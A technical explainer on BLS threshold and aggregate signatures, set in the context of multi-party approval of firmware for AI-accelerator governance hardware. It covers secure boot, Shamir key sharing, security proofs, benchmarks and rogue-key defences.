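# BLS threshold signatures and the cost of verifying them in chip hardware

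## What a chip checks before it runs new firmware

Dan Boneh, Ben Lynn and Hovav Shacham published the BLS signature scheme in 2001. Unlike most digital signatures, BLS signatures on the same message can be added together. Several people can each sign with a share of one key, and anyone can then combine the results into a single 48-byte signature. In the threshold version, any t of the n holders can produce a valid signature, but fewer than t cannot.

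Threshold signatures suit decisions that no one party should make alone, such as which firmware a chip may run. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. To check a BLS signature, the chip has to compute a pairing, an operation on elliptic curves that takes much more computation than any operation in the two common alternatives, ECDSA (a US federal standard) and Schnorr signatures.

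### One update, from signing to execution

Most modern processors run firmware only if it has a valid signature from the right party, a procedure called secure boot. A developer compiles the new firmware into a file, called the image, and runs it through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 32-byte digest. Changing one bit of the image changes the digest completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two images with the same digest. The holder of the private signing key signs the digest, and the signature travels with the image. The image can arrive by any channel, such as a website or a USB stick, because the chip relies only on the signature.

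On the chip, the work falls to the root of trust, the small block that holds or checks keys and decides which firmware may run. The first code it executes sits in the boot ROM, memory whose contents the factory sets for good. OpenTitan, an open-source root-of-trust design, is a convenient example because its documentation is public. According to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the ROM does the following each time the chip starts:

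1. It loads the manifest, a header that comes with the image and contains the signatures, the public keys and the address range of the code.
2. It looks for the manifest's public key among the keys that the manufacturer stored in one-time-programmable memory. If none matches, or if the match is a test key on a production chip, the boot fails.
3. It hashes the code together with selected facts about the device, such as all or part of its identity number. A signer can use these to restrict an image to particular chips.
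4. It checks an ECDSA signature against the digest and the stored key. Unless the manufacturer has turned this off, it also checks a signature under ML-DSA, a newer scheme designed to withstand quantum computers.
5. Only now does it make the memory that holds the new code executable, and jump there.

If the check fails, the ROM tries a second stored copy, and if that fails too, the chip does not start. If either copy passes, that code checks the next piece of software in the same way, and so on up to the operating system.

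Newcomers tend to overlook the second step, which is checking that the public key is one the chip trusts. A signature proves only that the signer held the private key matching a certain public key. An attacker can generate a new key pair, sign malicious firmware with it and enclose the public key, and the signature will verify. The chip therefore needs its own stored value to compare with, though this need not be the whole key. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, keeps a 48-byte hash in fuses, which are tiny on-chip links that the factory blows once and cannot restore. According to the ROM specification in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the ROM hashes the list of keys that arrives with the firmware and stops if the result differs from the hash in the fuses. That hash covers up to four elliptic-curve keys and a further set of quantum-resistant ones, so checking the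 keys of many approvers would take hardly more fuse space than checking one.

Caliptra also limits signature checks by requiring signatures only on the firmware image's short header. The header contains the hash of a table, which contains the hashes of the firmware files, so adding files adds hashing but no signature checks.

A signature doesn't expire on its own, so old firmware with known security holes still passes the signature check. Chips therefore keep a minimum version number in fuses or other protected memory and reject anything older. This is usually called rollback protection.

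AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, also check firmware signatures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that Nvidia's H100 has keys fused into it at manufacture and a secure boot process that verifies signed firmware.

The share of boot time spent checking signatures depends on the size of what the chip loads. In *Parallel Verification in RISC-V Secure Boot*, Saiki, Omori and Kimura added secure boot to a development board that did all the cryptography in software. In the late stage of the boot, which loads a 97 MiB file system and the Linux kernel, hashing took about 4.2 seconds and the three signature checks took under 0.3 seconds in total. In the early stage, where the files are small, signatures took about 1.15 of the 1.29 seconds of checking. A boot ROM is like the early stage because it typically authenticates one small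 piece of code. A slower signature scheme would noticeably lengthen that check, but could make little difference later in the boot, when hashing a large image takes most of the time.

### Why a mistake in boot ROM is permanent

The contents of a boot ROM are a physical pattern in the layers of the chip, so no update can change them. Security depends on this, because the first check would be useless if an attacker could rewrite the code that performs it, but it also prevents the manufacturer from changing that code.

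*Your aging iPhone might be vulnerable to a flaw Apple can't patch* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that researchers at a group named Paradigm Shift found a flaw in iPhones with an A12 or A13 chip. Specially crafted USB data, sent while the phone starts, can make the USB controller write to the wrong area of memory, which gives the attacker control before the operating system loads. Apple cannot repair the phones already sold, so the only remedy is a device with a newer processor. The flaw was in the code and hardware around the signatures, not in the signatures themselves. The risk of such flaws is one reason OpenTitan's designers keep the ROM as simple as they can.

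Keys are somewhat easier to change than code in ROM. Both OpenTitan and Caliptra have several key slots and a way to mark a key as revoked, but the signature algorithm in ROM is fixed. A chip whose ROM supports only ECDSA will never check a BLS signature at that stage, and a faulty pairing routine in ROM stays there for the life of the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that a hardware change to AI accelerators takes one to four years to reach all the leading designs, and that the previous generation remains useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years.

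### Points on a curve

ECDSA, Schnorr and BLS signatures all use elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions (x, y) to an equation such as y² = x³ + 4, which defines BLS12-381, the curve most used for BLS signatures. In cryptography, x and y are whole numbers modulo a large prime p, so every result wraps round and stays between 0 and p − 1. For BLS12-381, p is 381 bits long.

Two points P and Q on the curve have a sum, which is a third point on the curve. In a drawing with ordinary numbers, one puts a line through P and Q, finds the third place where it meets the curve, and reflects that place in the horizontal axis. In formulas, with λ = (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) as the slope of the line, the sum has the coordinates

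x₃ = λ² − x₁ − x₂ and y₃ = λ(x₁ − x₃) − y₁.

Adding a point to itself uses the tangent instead, which has slope 3x²/(2y) on this curve. The formulas also work modulo p, where dividing means multiplying by an inverse. One extra point, the "point at infinity", serves as zero.

Repeated addition gives multiplication by a whole number: 3P means P + P + P. A toy version of the curve with p = 13 has 21 points. Starting from P = (2, 5), the multiples run

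P = (2, 5), 2P = (12, 9), 3P = (8, 3), 4P = (6, 5), 5P = (5, 8), 6P = (7, 3), 7P = (0, 2)

and so on through the whole set. The points jump about with no visible order, and that is what makes the construction useful. Going forward is cheap even for enormous multipliers, because one can double repeatedly and add only where needed: 13P is 8P + 4P + P. A multiplier of 255 bits takes about 254 doublings and at most as many additions. Going backward, from the point to the multiplier, is the discrete logarithm problem. With 21 points one simply tries them all. On BLS12-381 the relevant group has about 2²⁵⁵ points, and the general methods of attack that eth2book's *Curve BLS12-381* describes need a number of steps near the square root of that, which is beyond any computer.

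The signer has a pair of keys. The private key is a secret number d, and the public key is the point D = dG, where G is a publicly known starting point. The signer uses d and the firmware's digest to compute a signature that nobody could compute without d. Anyone can verify the signature by checking an equation that contains only public values. In ECDSA, for example, the verifier derives two numbers u₁ and u₂ from the digest and the signature, computes the point u₁G + u₂D, and accepts if its x-coordinate agrees with a number in the signature. The two point multiplications take up nearly all of the computation. The chip needs no secret to verify a signature, which matters for what an attacker with a probe could learn.

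BLS verification checks that two pairings are equal. A pairing takes a point from each of two groups and returns an element of a third, and multiplying either point by a number raises the result to that power.

### Why more than one signature

The manufacturer normally signs firmware alone. Few people object to this for a phone or a graphics card, but they do when firmware is used to enforce rules on AI development, as several proposals suggest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an update that forbids training runs spread over more than 16 processors, with rollback protection so that nobody can return to the older, less restrictive version. Whoever can sign that update can also sign one that reverses it or cripples a rival's machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists, among the open problems of key management,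 the risk that the chip's designer might abuse its usual authority to sign updates. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which models the governance of deployed AI agents, goes further and treats whoever holds the licence-signing key as the governing authority, which would make custody of the key a constitutional question.

The most developed proposal comes from work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned. A small auditable processor would sit next to each AI accelerator, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, where it would monitor the accelerator and could enforce agreed rules. The rules have to change as the technology changes, so the processor must accept updates. Petrie and Aarne propose that it accept an update only if enough of a fixed set of parties have approved it, with bigger changes requiring more approvals.

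In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a basic scheme in which the approvers are major states or groups of states. Their public keys go into the device during assembly, and every approver must sign any new set of rules. Each therefore has a veto, which guards against abuse. But it also means that the most risk-tolerant approver sets the level of caution for all, and that agreement takes longer as the number of approvers grows. Requiring only a supermajority would be faster, but a controlling share of votes could then pass a rule that throttles a type of chip used mainly by one country. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason.

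If every approver must sign new firmware, and firmware also expires, say after three months to keep everybody on the current rules, one approver could shut down every device by refusing to sign a successor. So the scheme lets a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the existing version's expiry date. A chip might also need an operating licence to keep working. A signature from any one state on the list could be enough for that, so a device would be disabled only if all of them refused to sign. One device may therefore have to recognise three thresholds: all of n for new firmware, a majority of n for extensions, and one of n for licences.

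None of this exists yet. Ansari sorted 20 proposed hardware mechanisms by readiness and put joint cryptographic control of training runs in the lowest category, "speculative". There is no prototype, and it is still unclear how to manage the keys or what should happen when a signatory does not respond. Signing firmware jointly is easier than approving each training run, because updates are rare and a day's delay does little harm, but it raises the same question of who holds the keys.

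### Three ways to enforce joint approval

When firmware carries several ordinary signatures, the chip stores every approver's public key and counts the valid signatures. In Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode, the chip hashes the firmware once, then goes through the list of signatures, skipping unknown signers and any signer already counted. It checks each remaining signature and accepts the firmware as soon as the required number are valid. Skipping repeats is essential, because otherwise one approver could sign five times and be counted as five. The work grows with the number of approvals, but the method is conventional, and Caliptra's firmware header already carries signatures from both the chip's manufacturer and its owner.

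Holders who each have a share of a single ECDSA or Schnorr key can jointly produce one ordinary signature. The chip checks it the same way it checks signatures today. The extra work falls on the holders' machines, which have to exchange messages to produce the signature.

Each holder signs with a key share and sends one message, without communicating with the other holders. Anyone can combine enough of these messages into a single BLS signature, which the chip checks with pairings.

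With either kind of joint signature, the chip checks one signature against one public key, and the threshold depends on how the holders divided the key. A scheme like Aarne and Petrie's, which sets different thresholds for different acts, would therefore need a separate public key for each threshold. The small size of a BLS signature matters less here than on a blockchain, because five separate signatures of the kind Caliptra uses total 480 bytes, and Caliptra's header already reserves 4,628 bytes for a single quantum-resistant signature. The case for using BLS in firmware therefore depends on convenience for the signers.

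That convenience comes with three drawbacks on the chip: area, latency and physical exposure. Area is the silicon that the verifying circuit and its memory occupy, measured in gate equivalents, where one equivalent is the size of a simple logic gate. Ansari cites a design that verifies ECDSA signatures in about 9,000 gates. Latency is the time the check adds, which recurs at every start of the chip if the check is part of the boot sequence. Physical exposure matters because an attacker with the chip on a bench can replace the firmware and then disturb the supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check. Petrie and Aarne point out that the check can then wrongly pass on a chip without protection. A pairing takes longer to compute than an ECDSA check and has more intermediate steps, so more of the computation is open to disturbance and needs protection.

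## How key holders jointly produce one BLS signature

To sign with BLS, a key holder turns the message into a point P on the curve and multiplies P by the secret key. Since 2P + 3P = 5P, the signatures made with keys 2 and 3 add up to the signature made with key 5. In threshold signing, the holders sign with pieces of a key, and somebody adds up the results to get the signature for the whole key.

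### Signing and checking with one key

Call the pairing e, the two groups that supply its points G1 and G2, and the group that holds its results GT. Signers and verifiers can treat the pairing as a black box that obeys one rule:

e(aP, bQ) = e(P, Q)^(ab)

for any points P of G1 and Q of G2 and all whole numbers a and b. Multipliers can therefore move from one point to the other, so e(3P, 5Q), e(5P, 3Q) and e(P, 15Q) are all the same element. On BLS12-381 the three groups have the same prime number of elements, r, which is about 2²⁵⁵, and multipliers count modulo r.

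Boneh, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *BLS Signatures*, a draft internet specification, define the scheme for a single signer. The signer picks a random secret key x between 1 and r − 1 and publishes the public key pk = x·g2, where g2 is a fixed point of G2 that everybody knows. To sign a message m, the signer hashes it to a point H(m) in G1 and computes the signature

σ = x·H(m).

The verifier also computes H(m), and accepts if

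e(σ, g2) = e(H(m), pk).

A correct signature x·H(m) passes verification because e(x·H(m), g2) = e(H(m), g2)^x = e(H(m), x·g2). No other point of G1 passes, so each message has exactly one valid signature under a given key.

A forger knows H(m) and x·g2 and needs x·H(m). In elliptic-curve groups with a pairing, checking a proposed value of x·H(m) is easy, but as far as anyone knows, computing it without x is infeasible. *Threshold Signatures, Multisignatures and Blind Signatures* (Boldyreva, 2003) takes this gap as its starting point.

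The hash must produce a point whose multiplier, relative to a fixed point g1 of G1, nobody knows. Suppose instead that H(m) = h·g1, where h is the SHA-256 digest of the message. Anyone who saw one signature, xh·g1, could divide out h to get x·g1, then multiply that by the digest of any other message to forge its signature. Hash-to-curve procedures prevent this but add some work for the chip.

With this arrangement a signature takes 48 bytes and a public key 96. The draft also allows the reverse, with keys in G1 and signatures in G2, which swaps the two sizes.

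### Dividing the key

BLS is easy to share because signatures on the same message combine in the same way as their keys, as Mukherjee (2023) points out in *Exploring the power of Threshold BLS*. If two people sign the same message with keys x₁ and x₂, then a times the first signature plus b times the second is the signature for the key ax₁ + bx₂. So any method that rebuilds a secret key by multiplying each of its pieces by a constant and adding the results will also rebuild the key's signature from signatures made with the pieces.

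Adi Shamir published such a method in 1979. Two points determine a line, three determine a parabola, and in general t points determine a polynomial of degree t − 1. The secret is the polynomial's value at zero, and each holder gets its value somewhere else. Boldyreva applied this to BLS:

1. **Key shares.** Someone chooses a polynomial f(z) = x + a₁z + … + aₜ₋₁zᵗ⁻¹ with random coefficients modulo r. Holder number i receives the share f(i). The public key is pk = x·g2, and each holder also has a public share, pkᵢ = f(i)·g2.
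2. **Partial signatures.** Each holder who approves the message computes σᵢ = f(i)·H(m). This is ordinary BLS signing with the share in place of the key.
3. **Checking.** Anyone can test a partial signature with e(σᵢ, g2) = e(H(m), pkᵢ).
4. **Combining.** Anyone takes valid partial signatures from a set S of t holders and computes σ = Σ λᵢσᵢ, where λᵢ is the product of j/(j − i) over all the other holders j in S, modulo r.

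The weights λᵢ, called Lagrange coefficients, depend only on which holders are in S. They give the polynomial's value at zero from its values at t other points: Σ λᵢf(i) = f(0) = x. Multiplying both sides by H(m) shows that the combined σ equals x·H(m), the signature the whole key would have produced. The chip checks it against pk with the single-signer equation, without any information about the shares.

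Here, t is the number of signers needed. Boldyreva instead uses t for the number of dishonest holders that the scheme tolerates, so t + 1 holders must sign. *tBLS* (Bacho, Boldyreva and colleagues, 2026), a proposal to the US standards agency NIST, does the same.

### A 2-of-3 example

The toy curve with p = 13 has a point H = (8, 3) that reaches zero after seven steps. Its multiples are

H = (8, 3), 2H = (7, 3), 3H = (11, 10), 4H = (11, 3), 5H = (7, 10), 6H = (8, 10), 7H = 0.

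Let H be the hash of the message. Arithmetic on multipliers is now modulo 7. The secret key is 5 and the random coefficient is 4, so f(z) = 5 + 4z.

| Holder | Key share | Partial signature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | f(1) = 9 = 2 | 2H = (7, 3) |
| 2 | f(2) = 13 = 6 | 6H = (8, 10) |
| 3 | f(3) = 17 = 3 | 3H = (11, 10) |

If holders 1 and 2 sign, the weights are λ₁ = 2/(2 − 1) = 2 and λ₂ = 1/(1 − 2) = −1, which is 6 modulo 7. The combiner computes

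2·(7, 3) + 6·(8, 10) = (11, 3) + (8, 3) = (7, 10).

If holders 1 and 3 sign instead, the weights are λ₁ = 3/(3 − 1) = 5 and λ₃ = 1/(1 − 3) = 3, because dividing by 2 modulo 7 means multiplying by 4. The combiner computes

5·(7, 3) + 3·(11, 10) = (11, 10) + (7, 3) = (7, 10).

Both pairs get 5H, the signature under the key 5, although nobody used 5 as a key. Holders 2 and 3, with weights 3 and 5, also get 5H.

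A single share reveals nothing about x. Holder 1 knows that x plus the random coefficient equals 2 modulo 7, but each of the seven possible values of x has exactly one matching coefficient. In a full-size scheme, t − 1 shares likewise leave every key equally likely, no matter how much computing power is available. The public key does determine x, but finding x from it requires solving the discrete logarithm problem.

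### What each holder has to do

Cryptographers call this kind of signing non-interactive because no holder has to wait for another, and their replies can arrive days apart. To sign a firmware update, a holder receives the image, inspects it, hashes it to a point on the curve, multiplies that point by their key share and sends back the 48-byte result. The machine that stores the key share can stay offline, since a memory stick can carry the image in and the reply out.

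BLS signing also uses no random numbers. An ECDSA or Schnorr signer needs a nonce, a fresh secret number for every signature, and using the same nonce for two different messages reveals the private key. In threshold Schnorr, the holders usually communicate in two rounds and must keep their nonces safe between them, so restoring a machine from a backup could make a holder reuse a nonce and reveal its key share. A BLS holder stores only its key share, and signing the same message twice produces the same 48 bytes.

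The holders also don't need to know who else will sign. The weights depend on who took part, but the combiner applies them after the holders have signed. If two of nine holders don't answer, the combiner uses replies from others and nobody has to start again.

The combiner holds no secret and does not need to be trusted. The firmware's developer could do the job, or several people could do it separately and arrive at the same signature. A dishonest combiner cannot turn approvals of one image into a signature on another. It can withhold the result, but someone else can then combine the same messages. If a holder sends a wrong value, the pairing check identifies that holder. Bacho and colleagues also describe a way to check a whole batch at once, in which the combiner picks random numbers rᵢ and tests whether e(Σ rᵢσᵢ, g2) = e(H(m), Σ rᵢpkᵢ). The random numbers stop two wrong values from cancelling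 each other out.

Holders cannot withdraw a partial signature once they have sent it. A combiner who is one partial signature short can keep the others for months and complete the signature when the last one arrives, even if some holders have changed their minds by then. Including an expiry date in the signed message reduces this problem.

Earlier threshold schemes were harder to use. Boldyreva compared hers with a 1996 threshold version of DSS, the standard from which ECDSA descends. In that version, the holders had to communicate a lot to compute shares of products and reciprocals of secret numbers, and the scheme tolerated dishonesty only from less than a quarter of them. A threshold RSA scheme from 2000 was non-interactive and, like Boldyreva's, tolerated dishonesty from any number of holders below half, but it needed a trusted dealer to create the key.

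### Creating a key that nobody has held

Key generation is simple with a dealer, who picks the polynomial, hands out the shares and then deletes everything. But the dealer learns x and could keep a copy. If the approvers are rival states, none of them will accept another as dealer.

In distributed key generation, every holder acts as a dealer for part of the key. Das and Ren, in *Adaptively Secure BLS Threshold Signatures from DDH and co-CDH*, build on a common protocol of this kind, which in its plain form has three phases:

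1. Each holder i picks a random polynomial fᵢ and sends the value fᵢ(j) privately to each holder j. Holder i also broadcasts every coefficient multiplied by a fixed point, which commits holder i to the polynomial without revealing it.
2. Each holder checks the values received against the broadcasts and complains publicly about any that don't match. The accused must publish the disputed value, and the others exclude anyone who cannot produce a correct one.
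3. Each holder adds up the values received from everyone still in the group. The sum is a share of the polynomial f = Σ fᵢ, and adding the broadcast constant terms gives the public key.

Nobody ever computes the private key x, and reconstructing it would take t holders. Unlike signing, generating the key this way needs several rounds of communication and a reliable way to broadcast. But the holders can do it once, before the factory fixes the public key, or a hash of it, in the chip.

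The holders can later replace their shares without changing the public key. They jointly create a random polynomial whose value at zero is 0, and each holder adds its value at their own point to their old share. In the 2-of-3 example, adding 2z turns the shares 2, 6 and 3 into 4, 3 and 2, and the secret is still 5. If the holders erase their old shares, a thief who steals one share this year and another after the refresh can't combine them to recover the secret. Boldyreva showed that her scheme meets the conditions for a known protocol of this type. This is valuable for chips because a committee can renew its shares for decades without changing the fuses.

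Unanimous approval, which Aarne and Petrie want for new firmware, fits threshold BLS less well. Bacho and colleagues require that fewer than half of the holders be dishonest, which limits the threshold to 3 of 5 or 5 of 9. The equations also work for 5 of 5, but Das and Ren point out that when most holders may be dishonest, no scheme can both prevent forgery and guarantee that a signature gets made. A veto rule doesn't need the second guarantee, since a single refusal is supposed to block the update. Das and Ren's proof against forgery covers thresholds up to unanimity if a trusted party sets up the keys. Their distributed key generation assumes an honest majority, though they expect that a newer technique could remove this condition. Adding up ordinary BLS signatures from separate keys is another way to require everybody's approval, and it needs no shared key.

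### What the security proofs assume

The proofs that BLS signatures are unforgeable are conditional. They show that a successful forger could be used to solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe to be infeasible. For BLS, the basic problem is computational Diffie–Hellman (CDH), which is to find ab·g given the points g, a·g and b·g, but neither a nor b.

Boldyreva proved her scheme secure on this assumption against a static attacker, who must choose which holders to corrupt before the protocol begins. Das (2025), in *A deep dive in Threshold BLS Signature Scheme*, sketches how such a proof works, using one group for simplicity. A solver who wants ab·g simulates the whole signing system for the forger:

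1. The solver announces a·g as the public key. The secret key is therefore a, which the solver doesn't know.
2. The forger has already named t − 1 holders to corrupt. The solver invents random shares for them and hands these over. Together with a·g, they determine the public shares of all the other holders.
3. When the forger asks for a signature on some message, the solver picks a number k and declares that the message hashes to k·g. The signature is then k·(a·g), which the solver can compute without a.
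4. For one message, the solver declares the hash to be b·g. If the forger signs that message, the forgery is a·(b·g), the answer to the CDH problem.

The solver has to guess which message the forger will attack, so the proof becomes weaker as the number of hashed messages grows. The proof also models the hash function as an idealised random table whose entries the solver may fill in. This is called the random oracle model, and most proofs for practical signature schemes rely on it.

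The second step fails against an adaptive attacker, who watches the system and then decides whom to bribe or hack. The solver knows only t − 1 shares, and the attacker may ask for a different one. Das and Ren reject having the solver guess in advance which holders the attacker will corrupt, because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of holders. With nine holders and a threshold of five, however, there are just 126 possible groups of four, and guessing lowers the proven security by only about 7 bits. With 129 holders and a threshold of 65, there are about 2¹²⁵ groups, and the proof guarantees practically nothing. For a handful of firmware approvers, then, the 2003 proof already gives reasonable assurance against adaptive attackers. The later proofs matter most for large networks, such as blockchains.

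Proofs of adaptive security may still matter for standardisation. Crites (2026), in *On the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures*, notes that NIST strongly prefers schemes that have one. Crites adds that a scheme without such a proof is not necessarily insecure, although a failure could be catastrophic.

*On the Adaptive Security of the Threshold BLS Signature Scheme* (Bacho and Loss, 2022) gave the first such proof for Boldyreva's scheme. The proof requires two stronger assumptions. One is the algebraic group model, which supposes that an attacker can produce new points only by adding and multiplying points already seen, and can explain how. The other is that the one-more discrete logarithm problem is hard, meaning that someone who may ask for the solutions of k discrete logarithms still cannot solve k + 1 of them. In the proof, the solver uses these requests to obtain the shares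 that an adaptive attacker demands.

The proof loses very little security. According to Bacho and colleagues, an attacker's chance of forging a signature is at most four times the chance of solving the one-more problem, plus 4Q²/r, where Q counts the attacker's hash and signature requests. Even with 2⁸⁰ requests, the second term is about 2⁻⁹³. The proof also covers a simple 1991 method of distributed key generation, which Boldyreva had avoided because a dishonest participant can skew the choice of key.

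Bacho and Loss also showed that this scheme cannot be proven secure without a strong interactive assumption, even in the algebraic group model. *On the Adaptive Security of Key-Unique Threshold Signatures* (Ciampi, Crites and colleagues, 2025) extended the negative result to all schemes in which each public share corresponds to exactly one secret share. For a broad class of proof methods, no standard assumption such as CDH is enough once the attacker may corrupt more than a certain fraction (half, according to Crites) of the number of corrupted holders the scheme is meant to tolerate.

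Das and Ren avoided the obstacle by changing the shares. In a simplified version of their scheme, each holder has an ordinary share s(i) and a second share q(i) from a random polynomial with q(0) = 0. The partial signature is s(i)·H₀(m) + q(i)·H₁(m), where H₀ and H₁ are different hash functions. When the combiner applies the Lagrange weights, the second part becomes q(0)·H₁(m), which is zero, leaving an ordinary BLS signature. The full scheme uses three polynomials. Many combinations of secret shares fit the same public share, which gives the solver enough freedom to answer an adaptive attacker. The proof needs only the random oracle model, a version of CDH for two groups, and the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption that nobody can tell ab·g from a random point in the group that holds the signatures.

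The chip would verify the final signature in the same way, but signing would become somewhat less simple for the key holders. Partial signatures could no longer be checked with a pairing, so each holder would attach a short proof that its partial signature is correct, using a fresh random number to make the proof.

*UC4Free! Existing Threshold Signatures are UC Secure* (2026) proves that unmodified threshold BLS stays secure as a component of larger protocols that run alongside it.

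### How long signing takes

Bacho and colleagues published their write-up in January 2026 as a preview, and NIST has yet to confirm a deadline for full submissions. They measured a Go program on a rented Amazon server, a t3.2xlarge instance with eight virtual cores at 2.5 GHz and 32 GB of memory. A key holder took 0.81 milliseconds to sign, and checking one partial signature took 1.12 milliseconds. With the threshold parameter set to 64, which means 65 signers, checking and combining the partial signatures took 74.01 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent on the checks.

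A combiner can save most of this time by combining the partial signatures first and checking only the final signature. This optimistic approach took 7.7 milliseconds. If the final check fails, the combiner tests the partial signatures one by one, discards the bad ones and combines again. Each failure identifies at least one key holder who cheated, so if the group then excludes the cheaters, the slow path can occur only a limited number of times.

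Das and Ren compared three variants on the same type of server.

| Scheme | Signing (ms) | Checking one partial signature (ms) | Partial signature (bytes) | Combining with all checks, parameter 64 (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boldyreva's | 0.81 | 1.12 | 96 | 74.01 |
| Boldyreva's, with an attached proof in place of the pairing check | 1.20 | 0.76 | 160 | 55.43 |
| Das and Ren's | 3.92 | 2.16 | 224 | 149.52 |

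The first row has the same timings as the NIST write-up, but there Bacho and colleagues give the signature size as 48 bytes. So the timings probably come from the reverse arrangement, with signatures in the larger group G2. Signing in G1 should be faster because arithmetic there is simpler. The tests also ran on one machine and left out network delays.

Neither point matters much for firmware. Five approvers would take days to review an update, and a server would check and combine their partial signatures in less than ten milliseconds. The chip does the same work whether one person signed or 65 did.

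## Aggregate signatures and showing who signed

Every group of holders that reaches the threshold produces the same signature, so the chip can verify that enough of them approved the firmware but not which ones. Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, call such schemes private. Privacy suits a company that splits a web server's key among several machines and doesn't want attackers to learn how many they must break into. A bank that needs three of five executives to authorise a transfer wants an accountable scheme, so that it can identify the three signers after a fraud.

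A council that approves firmware for AI chips is more like the bank, because if an update cripples one country's machines, the other members will want to know who signed it. *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem) points out that adding the signers' names to the signed message doesn't help, because the signers can name somebody else. Keeping the partial signatures as evidence also fails if the signers collude, since any t holders can pool their shares and compute everyone else's. In the 2-of-3 example, holders 1 and 2 have the shares 2 and 6, which give f(z) = 5 + 4z and therefore holder 3's share, f(3) = 3. They can then make a partial signature that passes the check against holder 3's public share.

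The signers can't do this if each approver has a separate key. BLS still lets anyone compress the separate signatures into one.

### Adding up signatures and keys

Suppose each approver i generates a private key xᵢ and publishes pkᵢ = xᵢ·g2. Approvers 1 to k sign the same message m, and somebody adds up the results to get σ = σ₁ + … + σₖ. The chip adds up the same approvers' public keys and checks

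e(σ, g2) = e(H(m), pk₁ + … + pkₖ).

The aggregate signature σ = (x₁ + … + xₖ)·H(m) is the ordinary BLS signature for the key x₁ + … + xₖ, so checking it takes two pairings however many approvers signed. The check needs no Lagrange weights because the public key changes with the set of signers.

Signatures on different messages also add up. A pairing turns sums into products, e(P + Q, R) = e(P, R)·e(Q, R), so the check becomes

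e(σ, g2) = e(H(m₁), pk₁) · … · e(H(mₙ), pkₙ).

Verifying the aggregate takes n + 1 pairings, while checking the n signatures separately would take 2n. In their internet draft, Boneh and colleagues suggest using this for certificate chains, in which each certificate is used to verify the next. A chain of three would need four pairings instead of six.

Boneh, Drijvers and Neven note in *BLS Multi-Signatures With Public-Key Aggregation* (2018) that anyone can add the signatures together, even long after the signers have gone offline.

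The largest user is the Ethereum blockchain, where computers called validators vote on each block. According to eth2book, an early-2018 design could support only about 900 validators because of the message traffic, and aggregation raised the limit to hundreds of thousands. Each combined vote includes one bit per committee member to show who signed. Two combined votes can be merged only if no member appears in both, since one bit can't show that a signature was included twice.

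### A key that cancels other keys

Simple aggregation has a serious weakness, the rogue-key attack. After approver 1 has published pk₁, an attacker picks a number b and publishes pk₂ = b·g2 − pk₁. The two keys now add up to b·g2, so

e(b·H(m), g2) = e(H(m), b·g2) = e(H(m), pk₁ + pk₂).

The attacker can compute b·H(m) alone, and it passes as a joint signature by both parties. The last of nine approvers to publish a key could subtract four colleagues' keys in this way and satisfy a 5-of-9 rule without anyone else signing.

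The attacker does not know b − x₁, the private key for pk₂, and so cannot sign with pk₂ on its own. The draft defines three defences.

Its basic scheme rejects any aggregate in which two messages are the same. This prevents the attack, but a council whose members all sign the same firmware image can't use the scheme.

With message augmentation, each signer puts their public key in front of the message before hashing it, so no two signers hash the same message. Nobody has to vet the keys for this purpose, but the chip can no longer use the two-pairing shortcut. Five approvals require five hashes to the curve and six pairings.

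The third defence is a proof of possession. Each signer signs their own public key once, publishing x·H′(pk), where H′ is a hash-to-curve function kept separate from H. An attacker with a rogue key can't compute this value. If H′ were the same as H, the attacker could persuade approver 1 to sign the bytes of pk₂ as a message, then subtract the result from b·H(pk₂) to get a valid proof. The two-pairing check is safe once somebody has checked the proofs. According to the draft, it gives no security against forged aggregates without them.

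Proofs of possession fit a fixed council best. Boneh, Drijvers and Neven call them difficult to enforce in practice, and Baldimtsi, Chalkias and colleagues object in *Subset-optimized BLS Multi-signature with Key Aggregation* that blockchains which regularly change their signers' keys would need new proofs each time. Neither objection matters much for nine approvers who present their keys before the factory makes the chip. Each member can check the other eight proofs on a laptop, and has good reason to, since a rogue key would let its owner forge that member's approval. The chip never receives the proofs. It only has to confirm, using a hash stored in its fuses, that its keys are the nine the members checked.

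Baldimtsi and colleagues offer an alternative without proofs that replaces each key once with a multiple of itself, using a multiplier derived from a hash. This stops an attacker from arranging for keys to cancel. Their security proof loses a factor of 2ⁿ for n signers, which is only 512 for nine signers but would make the proof worthless for hundreds.

### The work for a 5-of-9 council

With nine vetted keys, the chip does the following before it accepts an image:

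1. It hashes the list of nine public keys and compares the result with the hash in its fuses.
2. It reads a 9-bit list of signers and rejects the image if fewer than five bits are set.
3. It adds up the marked keys, which takes four point additions for five signers, and rejects the sum if it is the point at infinity.
4. It runs the ordinary BLS check with the sum as the public key.

If more than five approvers sign, the chip can start from a stored sum of all nine keys and subtract the keys of those who didn't sign. This way, it never needs more than four additions or subtractions, however many approvers sign.

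With a threshold key, the chip performs only the last step and checks that the key is the right one. The table compares the data the chip needs besides the image and the hash in its fuses.

| Design | Public keys (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Evidence of who signed (bytes) | Total (bytes) | Point additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold key in G2 | 96 | 48 | none | 144 | 0 |
| Nine keys in G2 | 864 | 48 | 2 | 914 | 4 |
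| Nine keys in G1 | 432 | 96 | 2 | 530 | 4 |
| Hash tree of summed keys in G2 | 96 | 48 | 225 | 369 | 0 |

The draft recommends 48-byte keys for aggregation because the keys soon take up more space than the signature. For firmware this saves 384 bytes, which hardly matters, and the chip must then hash the message into G2, where arithmetic takes more computation. A council would probably do better with 96-byte keys and 48-byte signatures.

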